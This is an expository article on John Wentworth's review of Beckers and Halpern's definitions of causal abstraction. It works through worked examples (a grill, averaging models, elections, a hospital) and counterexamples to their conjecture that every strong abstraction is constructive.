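# John Wentworth's review of Beckers and Halpern's definitions of causal abstraction

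## The post, causal models, and the most general definition of abstraction

People describe the same system at several levels of detail. They can describe a gas by its molecules or by its temperature and pressure, and an election by individual votes or by blocs of voters. Researchers in causal abstraction study when a simple causal description is faithful to a detailed one, so that someone who uses the simple description to predict the effect of a change gets the same answer as they would from the detailed one. Beckers and Halpern (2019) proposed a series of increasingly strict definitions of that relation in *Abstracting Causal Models*.

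On January 7, 2020, John Wentworth published a short review of Beckers and Halpern's paper *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites that host much informal work on AI alignment. The review is the sixth of 26 posts in his sequence *Abstraction 2020*, which he wrote on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The sequence's stated aim is a theory of abstraction suited to embedded agency, the problem of how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. In an earlier post, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth had argued that most of this problem is about abstraction. An agent inside the world must use a map much smaller than the world, so the map has to leave things out. But the agent also plans by using the map to predict what its actions would do, and the plans work only if changes on the map correspond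 to changes in the world. Beckers and Halpern try to define that correspondence exactly.

Wentworth warns that the post is fairly technical, has few examples, and is probably most useful when read alongside the paper. He adds that Beckers and Halpern themselves might want to skip to the last section, where he disputes one of their conjectures.

### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each internal variable, giving its value from the values of other variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill. Four variables get their values from outside the model: whether the gas is connected (0 or 1), where the knob stands (0 to 3), whether someone presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. These are the exogenous variables, and one setting of all four is a context. The other three variables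 follow from equations:

Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone presses the igniter, and the meat is on, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3, and the meat reaches 3 (well done).

An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values and leaves the other equations unchanged. The intervention Flame ← 1 replaces the equation for the flame with Flame = 1. The encyclopedia's example is pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. In the same context, the meat now comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3. Setting a value therefore differs from observing one. A cook who notices a low flame may conclude that someone turned the knob down, but learns nothing about the knob if he lit the kerosene himself. There is also an empty intervention, which sets no variables.

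Beckers and Halpern give each model a set of allowed interventions, those that somebody cares about or can carry out. If they also put a probability distribution on the contexts, each allowed intervention yields a distribution over the states of the internal variables.

Wentworth misstates which kind of model Beckers and Halpern use. He lists three (structural equations in general, structural equations without feedback loops, and Bayes nets) and writes that they use the first. They restrict themselves to acyclic models, in which the variables can be ordered in each context so that each depends only on earlier ones, though the order may change from one context to another. They add in a footnote that none of their definitions or results would change for the wider class of models whose equations have a unique solution. The mistake therefore doesn't affect the definitions, but any counterexample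 to the conjecture has to use acyclic models.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which Beckers and Halpern build on, does allow feedback loops, and it shows how a loop can arise from a system without one. For example, two quantities might each equal half of the other's value on the previous day plus a constant. In a day-by-day model of this system, every arrow runs from past to future. But the values at which the two quantities settle satisfy Y1 = Y2/2 + F1 and Y2 = Y1/2 + F2, where F1 and F2 are the constants, so each variable depends on the other.

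### Two routes to the same prediction

Suppose there are two models, a low-level one with variables X^L and a high-level one with variables X^H. Two maps connect them. The map τ (tau) takes each state of the low-level model to a state of the high-level model, for instance from the motions of all the molecules to a temperature and a pressure. The map ω (omega) takes each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level intervention. Wentworth's general condition is that, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

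P[X^H | do(ω(i))] = P[τ(X^L) | do(i)]

where do(i) means that someone has made the intervention i. Each side is a route from i to a high-level prediction. On the right, one makes the intervention in the detailed model, works out what happens to all the low-level variables, and only then summarises the result with τ. On the left, one translates the intervention with ω and makes it in the simple model, without looking at the details again. To find out what heating does to the pressure of a gas, one can follow the molecules and average at the end, or one can reason about temperature and pressure directly. The condition demands that both routes end at the same distribution.

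This is the relation that Rubenstein and colleagues call an exact transformation. Their definition also puts two conditions on ω that Wentworth leaves out. First, ω must be surjective, meaning that every high-level intervention is the translation of at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise the high-level model could include interventions that nobody can carry out. Second, ω must preserve order. If one low-level intervention does everything another does and more, its translation must do at least everything the other's translation does.

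Without the second condition, the high-level model could describe a system that nobody had touched as one that somebody had intervened on. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a system in which two variables always cancel, X2 = −X1, and the high-level model keeps only their sum. Without any intervention, the sum is always 0. One could therefore translate the empty intervention as "set the sum to 0", and with suitable choices elsewhere all the probabilities would still match.

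Their example of a summary that fails is total cholesterol. Experimenters used diets to raise or lower patients' total cholesterol, and some found more heart disease with higher cholesterol while others found less. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets that raise the total by the same amount count as the same high-level intervention but can affect heart disease differently. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* (2024), a later LessWrong post explaining Rubenstein and colleagues' paper, gives the general rule that a variable is a good choice if its effect is the same however one sets it at the low level.

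### An average that works and one that does not

Whether an average passes this test depends on the equations underneath it. Let the low-level model have two causes, X1 and X2, which take their values from the context, and two effects, with no noise:

Y1 = X1

Y2 = X1 + 2·X2

The map τ replaces the two Xs with their mean and the two Ys with their mean. In the two equations, X1 has coefficients 1 and 1, and X2 has coefficients 0 and 2. Each pair sums to 2, so each X adds twice its value to the total of the Ys, and mean(Y) = (2·X1 + 2·X2)/2 = 2·mean(X). Setting X to (1, 3) gives Y = (1, 7), and setting X to (3, 1) gives Y = (3, 5). In both cases mean(Y) is 4. The map ω sends both interventions to mean(X) ← 2, and the high-level equation also gives 4.

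If the coefficient 2 is changed to 1, then Y2 = X1 + X2. Setting X to (1, 3) now gives Y = (1, 4), with a mean of 2.5, and setting it to (3, 1) gives Y = (3, 4), with a mean of 3.5. In both cases mean(X) is 2. No equation that computes mean(Y) from mean(X) can return both 2.5 and 3.5 for the same input, so there is no high-level model in these two variables. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) calls the requirement that fails here the abstract invariance condition, and proposes a broader notion, projected abstraction, for summaries that violate it.

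Rubenstein and colleagues prove the general case. If there are n causes and m effects, and the coefficients in every column sum to the same number a, then mean(Y) equals (an/m)·mean(X) plus the average of any noise in the Ys. Their paper and the conference version of Beckers and Halpern's both misprint the factor as a/m, which would give 1 instead of the correct 2 in the example above.

The result also depends on which interventions the low-level model allows. Here it allows the empty intervention and those that set all the Xs, all the Ys, or everything. If an intervention set X1 to 5 and left X2 alone, the mean of the Xs would be (5 + X2)/2. That still varies with the context, so the intervention doesn't correspond to setting mean(X) to a value, and it changes the distribution of mean(X), so it doesn't correspond to leaving mean(X) alone either. The high-level model has no other way to treat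 mean(X), so ω can't map the intervention to anything. Rubenstein and colleagues say that in all their examples, a larger set of interventions would break the exactness.

Beckers and Halpern make the same point with an election. Ninety-nine voters fall into three groups, and voters in the same group respond the same way to two advertisements. The high-level model keeps each group's total and the winner. This works if one can change only the advertisements. If one can also fix the vote of voter 3, it is unclear what high-level intervention could match.

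### Why Beckers and Halpern want more

Restricting the interventions is reasonable in these cases, but it also makes the definition too easy to satisfy. The fewer interventions a model allows, and the fewer contexts have nonzero probability, the fewer cases there are in which the two routes must agree. Beckers and Halpern give an extreme example with two unrelated models.

Their example is abstract, but the grill and the averaging model can illustrate the same point. Suppose each model allows only the empty intervention and has one context with probability 1. In that context, the grill ends up with a flame of 3 and well-done meat, and the averaging model has X = (1, 3) and Y = (1, 7). If τ maps every state of the grill to that one state of the averaging model, both routes lead there with certainty, so the averaging model is an exact transformation of the grill. A second τ, which maps every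 state of the averaging model to the grill's one possible outcome, makes the grill an exact transformation of the averaging model, even though neither is a high-level description of the other.

In *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, a review of the competing definitions, Zennaro (2022) points out that Rubenstein and colleagues' version also lets the high-level model contain variables that nothing at the low level explains. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies to Beckers and Halpern that their complaint depends on the formalism. It starts from probabilities and causal kernels (rules for how an intervention changes the probabilities) instead of equations, and its consistency condition does not depend on the probability measure, so no choice of measure can hide a failure. But this defends a different definition and does not answer the criticism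 of exact transformations between equation models.

Beckers and Halpern's first repair is the uniform transformation, which keeps the maps τ and ω fixed and requires that, for every probability distribution on the low-level contexts, some distribution on the high-level contexts makes the transformation exact. This rules out some exact transformations, as a restricted version of the failed average shows. Suppose again that Y1 = X1 and Y2 = X1 + X2, but only contexts in which X1 and X2 are equal have positive probability, and the only allowed interventions are the empty one and those that set both Xs to the same value. Then mean(Y) is always 1.5·mean(X), and a high-level model with that equation and no noise is an exact transformation. It is not a uniform one, because if all the probability is on the context (1, 3), mean(X) is 2 and mean(Y) is 2.5, while the high-level equation gives 3.

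Oddly, the repair does not rule out the example that prompted it. Beckers and Halpern write that neither of their two unrelated models is a uniform transformation of the other, but each still is under the τ they specify. That τ maps every low-level state to the same high-level state, so the same high-level distribution matches any distribution on the low-level contexts. Only the next definition, τ-abstraction, excludes the pair, because it requires τ to map at least one low-level state to each high-level state.

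Wentworth skips uniform transformations because they seem to clean up a few weird cases without adding much conceptually. This undersells them. Beckers and Halpern prove that, at least when the allowed interventions are countable, a uniform transformation exists exactly when each low-level context u can be matched with a high-level context u′ such that, for every allowed intervention i, the two routes from i lead to the same state. In the average example that works, u′ is the mean of the values that u gives to the Xs. This condition requires agreement in each context and doesn't involve probability, and Beckers and Halpern carry it over into all their stricter notions. Wentworth still states the condition in terms of distributions.

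A uniform transformation still allows ω to pair a low-level intervention with any high-level intervention that makes the predictions agree, even if τ gives no reason to choose that one.

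## How the map between states fixes the map between interventions

Beckers and Halpern use two models with the same binary variables, X1 and X2, to show what can go wrong. In the first model, the context sets X1, and X2 = X1. In the second, the context sets each variable separately, and neither affects the other. The first model allows only the interventions X1 ← 0 and X1 ← 1, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω match X1 ← x in the first model with (X1, X2) ← (x, x) in the second. Both interventions always lead to the state (x, x), so each model is a uniform transformation of the other. But X1 causes X2 only in the first model, and neither model is a higher-level description of the other.

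The problem is the choice of ω. If τ changes nothing, then X1 ← x should translate to X1 ← x. With that translation, X2 follows X1 in the first model but stays at its context value in the second, so the predictions no longer match. Beckers and Halpern therefore compute ω from τ instead of choosing it separately, and call the result ω_τ.

### Computing ω_τ

Start with a low-level intervention that sets some variables to some values.

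1. Collect every low-level state in which those variables have those values. The other variables may take any values in their ranges.
2. Apply τ to each of these states, which gives a set of high-level states.
3. Look for a high-level intervention whose compatible states are exactly that set. There is at most one. If it exists, ω_τ returns it, and if not, ω_τ is undefined for the intervention.

In the averaging model, τ keeps only the mean of the Xs and the mean of the Ys. If an intervention sets X to (1, 3), mean(X) is 2 in every compatible low-level state, while mean(Y) can be anything. τ maps these states to exactly the high-level states compatible with mean(X) ← 2, so the intervention translates to mean(X) ← 2.

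In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth reaches the same rule from another direction. Since τ turns low-level values into high-level values, one would like to apply it to the values that the intervention sets. But an intervention sets only some of the variables, and τ may depend on the rest. He therefore compares sets:

{high-level states compatible with ω_τ(i)} = {τ(s) : s is a low-level state compatible with i}

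Wentworth calls this the main criterion behind ω_τ and skips the exact definition as "a bit dense". The only part of the definition he leaves out is that ω_τ is undefined when no high-level intervention satisfies the equality.

ω_τ depends only on τ and the ranges of the variables, so two low-level models that share these have the same ω_τ even if their equations differ. An intervention can therefore change which high-level state occurs and still translate to the empty intervention, because it leaves every high-level state possible. Most of the difficulties below come from this.

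### τ-abstraction and agreement in each context

A high-level model is a τ-abstraction of a low-level model if it meets three conditions. First, τ is surjective, so every high-level state comes from at least one low-level state. Second, there is a surjective map τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that, for every context u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i))

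Here M_L(u, i) is the state that the low-level model reaches in context u after intervention i, and M_H is defined the same way for the high-level model. Third, the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones.

The first condition excludes high-level models that contain more than the low-level model. Beckers and Halpern take an arbitrary model and add a binary variable X* that affects all the others. The old equations hold when X* is 1, and the other variables behave in some arbitrary way when X* is 0. If τ adds "X* = 1" to every state of the old model, the enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the old one, even though it is more detailed. It is not a τ-abstraction, because τ never produces a state with X* = 0.

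Wentworth describes a τ-abstraction as one that fits his general framework and uses ω_τ, "modulo some relatively minor technical conditions". But his framework requires only that the two models give the same probability distribution after each intervention, which is significantly weaker than the second condition.

For example, let X be whether a patient takes a drug and Y whether the patient recovers. In the low-level model, the drug does nothing, and half the patients recover either way. In the high-level model, half the patients recover only if they take the drug, and the other half recover only if they don't. In both models, a coin toss independent of everything else decides who takes the drug unless somebody intervenes. Let τ leave every state as it is, so that ω_τ maps every intervention to itself. Both models then give the same distribution after every intervention, including the empty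 one. Half the patients recover if everyone takes the drug, and half recover if nobody takes it.

The second model is therefore a correct abstraction of the first by Wentworth's equation, but it is not a τ-abstraction. Some low-level contexts describe a patient who recovers with or without the drug, and no high-level context does. Anyone asking whether the drug had saved a particular patient would get different answers from the two models.

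*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) finds similar problems with exact transformations, which also compare only distributions. In its example, a high-level model still counts as an exact transformation after losing one of its causal relationships. A transformation can also remain exact after swapping values that τ assigns, as long as the swapped values have the same probability, even when the new assignment has no causal meaning.

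### Strong τ-abstraction

A τ-abstraction still depends on a list of allowed interventions, and a short list makes it easy for the two models to agree. Beckers and Halpern define strong τ-abstraction to remove the choice of list. The low-level model must allow every intervention on which ω_τ is defined, the two models must still agree in each context, and every possible high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level one.

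Their example of a failure is an object in the earth's gravitational field. The low-level variables are its velocity V, height H and mass M, each set by the context. The high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy, K and P, which also come directly from the context. The map τ is the usual pair of formulas:

K = ½·M·V²

P = 9.81·M·H

The intervention M ← 2 fixes the mass at 2, but varying V and H can still produce any pair of energies. The intervention therefore excludes no high-level state, so ω_τ translates it to the empty intervention. But in the context where V, H and M are all 1, it changes the energies from K = 0.5 and P = 9.81 to K = 1 and P = 19.62. The corresponding high-level context would have to give both pairs of energies under the empty intervention, which is impossible.

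Beckers and Halpern write that the example meets neither of the two extra requirements for a strong abstraction, but it meets one of them, because the translations include every high-level intervention. Setting velocity and mass together translates to setting the kinetic energy alone, and setting height and mass together translates to setting the potential energy alone. The example is still not a strong abstraction, because the models give different results.

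Allowing fewer interventions restores a plain τ-abstraction. If the low-level model allows only the empty intervention and those that set all three variables, each low-level context corresponds to the high-level context with the same energies, and the models always agree. Beckers and Halpern consider this abstraction sensible and useful, and keep the weaker definition for such cases.

The requirement to reach every high-level intervention can also fail. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 by 100 black and white pixels, with one high-level variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. No low-level intervention fixes one count while leaving the other free to take every value from 0 to 5,000, so none corresponds to setting one count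 alone. Beckers and Halpern present this as a τ-abstraction that is not strong. Strictly, it does not meet their first condition either, since no grid has 5,000 black pixels in its upper half and none in its left half, so τ is not surjective. Replacing the two variables with a single count of the black pixels in the combined area solves both problems and gives a strong τ-abstraction.

Wentworth calls a τ-abstraction strong if the high-level model allows every intervention. *Neural Causal Abstractions* uses much the same definition. Both leave out the requirement that the low-level model allow every intervention on which ω_τ is defined, and this changes which abstractions count as strong.

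In the full version of their paper, Beckers and Halpern give an example that separates the two definitions. The context sets three binary variables, X1, X2 and X3. The first high-level variable is 1 if X1 or X3 is 1, and the second is 1 if X2 or X3 is 1. The intervention X3 ← 0 excludes no high-level state, so it translates to the empty intervention. But it changes the high-level outcome in a context where X3 alone would have been 1, so the abstraction is not strong. If the low-level model allows only interventions that include X3 ← 0, the models agree in each context and the translations still include every high-level intervention, so this restricted version would count as strong under the shorter definition.

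### Constructive τ-abstraction

In the last three examples, the mass, the upper-left quarter of the grid, and X3 are parts of the low-level model that each contribute to two high-level variables. A constructive τ-abstraction does not permit this. A strong τ-abstraction is constructive if one can divide the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and compute each high-level variable from its own group alone. There may also be a leftover group that the high-level model ignores. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice. They also conjecture that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong τ-abstraction is constructive.

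The election with 99 voters illustrates the definition. The low-level model contains the advertisements, the votes (0 or 1) and their total T. The high-level model keeps the advertisements and adds the three group totals G1, G2 and G3 and a variable for whether the yes side has won, which requires more than 49 votes. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables: votes 1 to 33 for G1, votes 34 to 66 for G2, votes 67 to 99 for G3, T for the result, and each advertisement for itself.

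Setting the votes of voters 1 to 33 so that 20 of them are yes votes makes G1 equal 20 in every compatible state and lets the other high-level variables still take any values, so the intervention translates to G1 ← 20. Setting T to 60 translates to a win for the yes side. If only voter 3's vote is set to yes, G1 can be anything from 1 to 33. This is neither a single value nor the full range from 0 to 33, so ω_τ is undefined for this intervention. This resolves the earlier puzzle about changing one vote, since no high-level intervention matches that change and a strong abstraction doesn't need one.

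Lorenz and Tull (2026) work through this example in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* and show that the two routes agree for an intervention on G1. In their version, each group's exogenous variable is the list of its 33 voters' exogenous variables. The high-level model has fewer internal variables but keeps all the detail of the contexts, and voters in the same group don't have to respond alike.

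Separate groups are not sufficient under Beckers and Halpern's definition. Two of their statements about the averaging model are wrong if the variables can take any real value, as in their example. The first, which appears in both the published paper and the longer online version, is that the model is a constructive abstraction. The second is that ω_τ is defined on exactly the interventions the model allows.

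In the version with two Xs, for example, an intervention can set X1 to 5 and leave X2 free. X2 can still take any value, so mean(X) and mean(Y) can too. The intervention excludes no high-level state, so ω_τ translates it to the empty intervention. But in the context that gives X = (1, 3), mean(X) is 2 without the intervention and 4 with it. This is the same failure as with the mass of the falling object. The averaging model is a τ-abstraction for the interventions it allows, but it isn't a strong one, so it isn't constructive.

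The claim becomes true if the variables have bounded ranges. Suppose each X lies between 0 and 1 and each Y between 0 and 3, with the equations Y1 = X1 and Y2 = X1 + 2·X2. Setting X1 to 1 now restricts mean(X) to values between 0.5 and 1. As with voter 3, this is neither a single value nor the full range, so ω_τ is undefined and the intervention no longer counts against the claim. Whether the abstraction is strong therefore depends on the ranges of the variables, even when the equations and averages stay the same.

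Beckers and Halpern's definition of a constructive abstraction does not require the exogenous variables to be divided into separate groups too, which a reader asked about in a comment on *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. For example, suppose the low-level model has binary exogenous variables U1 and U2, with X1 equal to 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and X2 = U2. The high-level model has the same X1 and X2, but sets X1 = W1 and X2 = W2, where W1 and W2 are its exogenous variables. If τ leaves states unchanged, the models agree in each context after every intervention, even though W1 depends on both U1 and U2, and W2 also depends on U2. Lorenz and Tull would not count this pair as constructive, because their definition also requires separate groups of exogenous variables.

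### How later work uses the constructive definition

Later researchers have mostly adopted the constructive notion, with changes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, credit Beckers and Halpern with making it explicit and trace the idea to work by Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. They start from the groups and translate only interventions that set whole groups. An intervention on X1 alone then has no translation, whatever the variables' ranges, and the averaging model counts as constructive.

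Lorenz and Tull, who call constructive abstraction "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion, get the same result by reversing the map, so that it goes from each set of high-level variables to the corresponding low-level groups. Intervening on those groups and translating the outcome to the high level must then give the same result as translating the chosen values first and intervening at the high level. This must hold for all values of the groups and of the exogenous variables, which preserves Beckers and Halpern's agreement in each context. Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter version, in which each high-level equation must match a combination of low-level equations. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet this condition.

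Geiger and colleagues apply the definition to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for understandable algorithms inside neural networks. The network is the low-level model and the proposed algorithm is the high-level one. In their worked example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y1), whether the second pair matches (Y2), and whether Y1 equals Y2. They built a small network by hand that carries out this algorithm. Four neurons in its first hidden layer form the group for Y1, the other four form the group for Y2, and the neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm go into the leftover group.

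To test such a match, a researcher runs the network on one input, records the values of the Y1 neurons, and sets those neurons to the recorded values while the network processes a second input. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Suppose the first pair doesn't match in the first input and both pairs match in the second. The algorithm then has Y1 = False and Y2 = True, so it outputs False, and the network must do the same.

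Most settings of the hidden neurons never arise from any input, and it is unclear what they would mean in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the map from a group of neurons to its high-level variable be undefined for some values, so the researcher has to check agreement only for values that the network produces. Beckers and Halpern require the map to cover all values.

The main obstacle in real networks is that the groups may not exist. Geiger and colleagues write that high-level concepts typically correspond to features spread over overlapping sets of neurons. In one of their small examples, two neurons store two inputs in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. Each neuron depends on both inputs, so changing either neuron alone disturbs both stored values. They first rotate the coordinates back, which gives an equivalent model with one variable for each stored value,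 and then divide the variables into groups.

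## Must every strong abstraction group the variables separately?

The map τ acts on whole states, so one low-level variable can contribute to several high-level ones. Zennaro lists this kind of splitting among the freedoms that Rubenstein and colleagues' definition allows. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that a strong τ-abstraction that "perhaps satisfies a few minor technical conditions" is always constructive, which would rule out such splitting. They offer no proof and don't name the conditions, but their examples fit the conjecture. For instance, the falling object's mass contributes to both energies, and that abstraction isn't strong.

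If the conjecture is right, anyone searching for a strong abstraction can start by looking for separate groups of low-level variables, as Geiger and colleagues do. Otherwise, that search can miss high-level models that meet every other requirement.

### Particles and fluids

Wentworth's verdict is "I think this conjecture is probably wrong", because constructive abstraction can't handle a change of ontology, meaning a change in what kinds of things a model is about. His example is a fluid made of particles that interact only when they are close together, like a large number of billiard balls. There are two ways to write down the detailed model:

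- The Lagrangian representation has a variable for each particle at each time, giving its position and momentum.
- The Eulerian representation has a variable for each place at each time, giving the density of mass and momentum there.

In the Eulerian version, what happens at a place depends only on what happened nearby a moment earlier. In the Lagrangian version, any particle might collide with any other, so the equation for each particle has to refer to all the others. Wentworth calls this dynamic structure, meaning that the values of the variables determine which variables interact.

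The high-level model is the ordinary fluid model, whose interactions are local in space and time. Wentworth argues that it is a constructive abstraction of the Eulerian version because each high-level variable summarises a fixed set of places. The Lagrangian version has no such fixed groups, because particles move in and out of each patch of fluid. But the two detailed versions contain the same information, so presumably the fluid model is a τ-abstraction of both. If so, it is a τ-abstraction of the Lagrangian version without being a constructive one.

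The step that rests on "presumably" is weak because an intervention sets whole variables. This makes ω_τ, the translation that τ determines, depend on how the detailed model divides the world into variables. Moving one particle sets one variable in the Lagrangian version but changes the densities at two places in the Eulerian version. Two models can therefore carry the same information while only one has the right interventions. The Lagrangian and Eulerian versions don't carry quite the same information either, because the densities don't show which identical particle is where.

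Wentworth also suggests repairing the conjecture by letting the grouping depend on the values of the low-level variables. A patch of fluid would then correspond to whichever particles are in it at the time. He wrote that, off the top of his head, he knew of no counterexample to the revised conjecture.

### The fluid example fails

A researcher working under Frederick Eberhardt, whose work on building macro-variables Beckers and Halpern cite, asked Wentworth in the comments to write up his counterexample. The researcher had also thought the conjecture obviously false, but every counterexample he tried to build either wasn't a strong abstraction or needed a model with feedback loops.

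Wentworth replied that the fluid example fails because it isn't a τ-abstraction. He added that this made him think τ-abstraction applies much less widely than he had first believed. He didn't say why the example isn't a τ-abstraction, but it's easy to reconstruct a likely reason.

If 100 particles are spread across four cells and the high-level variables are the number of particles in each cell, a strong abstraction needs a low-level intervention that sets the first cell's count to 30 and leaves the other three counts free. Fixing 30 particles inside the first cell is not enough, because any particle left free might also be there. The intervention has to fix the position of every particle, which fixes all four counts, so no low-level intervention can set one cell's count alone.

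The counts must also add up to 100, so τ never produces a high-level state with any other total. This means τ is not surjective, and the model fails the first condition for even a plain τ-abstraction. The pixel grid has the same two faults.

### Wentworth's second counterexample

In the same reply Wentworth proposed a replacement that keeps the dynamic structure and drops the physics. The low-level model has variables X1 to Xn with any equations among them, a random permutation σ, and variables

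Y_i = g(X_σ(i), U_i)

where the U_i are independent noise terms with the same distribution. Each Y reads one of the Xs, and σ determines which. The high-level model has the same Xs, now written X′, and variables Z_i = g(X′_i, noise), so each Z reads the X with its own number. The map τ copies the Xs and uses σ to put the Ys back in order.

The case n = 2 can be pictured as two patients and two testing machines. X1 and X2 are the patients' true conditions (0 or 1), and σ assigns the patients to the machines, either straight (patient 1 to machine 1) or crossed. Y1 and Y2 are the machines' readings, and U1 and U2 are the machines' faults. Z1 and Z2 are the same readings listed by patient. Setting patient 1's result requires fixing the assignment and then setting the reading of the machine that patient 1 is using. Wentworth notes that the choice of assignment is arbitrary but has to be made.

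Wentworth was "pretty sure" that this is a strong τ-abstraction. It isn't constructive for this τ, because every Z depends on σ. He doubted that another τ would make it constructive but didn't rule it out, and he asked readers to look for mistakes.

The noise creates a gap in the argument. The tests from here through the next two subsections are original derivations from Beckers and Halpern's definitions, not results from Wentworth or a published paper.

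Wentworth lists the interventions that set σ together with a reading, but ω_τ is also defined for setting σ alone. If only the assignment σ is fixed, the patients' results can still take any values, so ω_τ maps this intervention to the empty one. Setting σ alone should therefore not change the high-level outcome in any context.

Suppose both patients are healthy, machine 1 works, machine 2 reverses its result, and the context makes the assignment straight. Then patient 2 gets a false positive, so Z = (0, 1). If someone sets the assignment to crossed, patient 1 gets the false positive instead, so Z = (1, 0). The matching high-level context would have to produce both outcomes under the empty intervention, which is impossible.

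The probabilities still match. Each machine is equally likely to be faulty, so changing the assignment doesn't alter the distribution of results. The example therefore meets Wentworth's condition on distributions but not Beckers and Halpern's condition on each context.

Forbidding interventions that set only σ would not help. In the same context, one can cross the assignment and also set machine 1's reading to 0, and this joint intervention translates to Z2 ← 0. Patient 1 is then on the faulty machine and tests positive, but the high-level model still gives patient 1 a negative result.

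### The version without noise

Without the noise, the example works. Let the context set X1, X2 and σ, and let Y_i be the condition of the patient on machine i, so that Y_i = X_σ(i). At the high level, Z1 = X′1 and Z2 = X′2. The matching high-level context includes the patients' conditions but not the assignment.

Counting the empty one, there are 27 possible interventions on σ, Y1 and Y2. They fall into these cases:

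| Variables set | Possible values of (Z1, Z2) | Translation | Do the models agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or σ alone | All four pairs | Empty intervention | Yes, each patient gets the true result |
| One Y, to y | Every pair except (1−y, 1−y) | None | No test needed |
| Both Ys, to the same value y | Only (y, y) | Z1 ← y and Z2 ← y | Yes |
| Both Ys, to different values | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | None | No test needed |
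| σ and one Y | One Z fixed, the other free | Sets that Z | Yes, the other patient gets the true result |
| σ and both Ys | One pair | Sets both Zs | Yes |

Of the 27 interventions, 21 have a translation, and the models agree on all of them in every context. If an intervention also sets X1 or X2, its translation sets the corresponding X′, and the models still agree. The translations include every high-level intervention, because fixing the assignment and one reading can set either patient's result alone. The abstraction is therefore strong. Both models are also acyclic.

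The abstraction isn't constructive for this τ, because Z1 and Z2 each depend on σ, Y1 and Y2. Z1 equals Y1 under a straight assignment and Y2 under a crossed one.

No other τ makes it constructive either, which settles the doubt Wentworth left open, at least for this version. At the high level, setting X′1 always determines Z1, and setting X′2 always determines Z2. Under any grouping, the group for each Z must therefore contain something that the group for its X′ can affect. Only Y1 and Y2 depend on other low-level variables, so each Z's group needs one of them. That leaves X1, X2 and σ for the groups of X′1 and X′2, so at least one of those groups must consist of a single variable.

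That single variable would have to control a Z in every context, but none of the three can. X1 has no effect on a machine testing patient 2, and X2 has no effect on a machine testing patient 1. Changing σ has no effect on either reading when both patients have the same condition.

### Which technical conditions could save the conjecture?

The conjecture is therefore false without extra conditions. It is hard to refute if "a few minor technical conditions" are allowed, because anyone can add a condition that excludes a given counterexample. It is more useful to ask whether some reasonable condition excludes every counterexample.

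One candidate requirement is that every low-level state occurs in some context without intervention. The noiseless example fails it, because a machine never misreports a patient's condition unless someone sets its reading, but a smaller example meets it.

A chair and a member vote on a motion. The low-level variables are their ballots. The chair can mark yes or no, and the member can mark yes, no, or "with the chair". The context sets both ballots, and neither affects the other. The high-level variables are the two votes as counted. In the high-level model, the context sets the chair's vote and determines whether the member votes yes, votes no, or copies the chair. The map τ converts the ballots to votes, counting "with the chair" as whatever the chair voted.

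Setting the chair's ballot translates to setting the chair's vote, and setting the member's ballot to yes or no translates to setting the member's vote. Setting the member's ballot to "with the chair" has no translation, because the two votes must be equal but could be yes or no. Setting both ballots translates to setting both votes. The models agree in every context, and the translations include every high-level intervention, so this is a strong abstraction.

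The chair's ballot nevertheless contributes to both votes. No other τ can separate the groups. Each group would have to contain one ballot, and neither ballot affects the other, but at the high level the chair's vote sometimes determines the member's.

Wentworth's proposed repair seems to work for only one of the two examples. In the hospital example, a grouping that depends on σ works well because each result comes from its own machine once the assignment is known. In the voting example, letting the grouping vary doesn't seem to separate the two votes, because both come from the chair's ballot when the member's ballot is marked "with the chair". Wentworth didn't define the repair precisely enough to settle this.

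Lorenz and Tull mention a stronger candidate as a possible way to strengthen strong abstraction. When one intervention follows another, the later one overrides the earlier one wherever they conflict. Instead of requiring only that ω preserve order, they suggest requiring that translating two successive interventions and then combining them give the same result as combining them first and then translating. All their own examples of strong abstraction satisfy this condition.

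Both counterexamples violate this condition. In the hospital example, the first intervention makes the assignment straight and sets machine 1's reading to 1, which translates to Z1 ← 1. The second then sets the assignment to crossed, which translates to the empty intervention. Combining the translations gives Z1 ← 1. But combining the low-level interventions gives a crossed assignment with machine 1 reading 1, which translates to Z2 ← 1.

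This condition is enough to make the conjecture true if there are finitely many variables and each high-level variable has at least two possible values. Suppose that ω_τ respects succession whenever the interventions involved have translations, and that some low-level variable V affects two high-level variables, A and B.

1. Consider any low-level intervention that translates to setting a single high-level variable. Starting from any state, it must leave all the other high-level variables as they were.
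2. Such an intervention can't set V. If it did, it would erase every difference that V makes. But it has to leave at least one of A and B unchanged, and both depend on V.
3. One can therefore hold V at any value and still reach every high-level state, by setting the high-level variables one at a time. Setting V alone excludes no high-level state, so it translates to the empty intervention.
4. By the succession condition, setting V then never changes the high-level state. So V affects neither A nor B, which contradicts the assumption.

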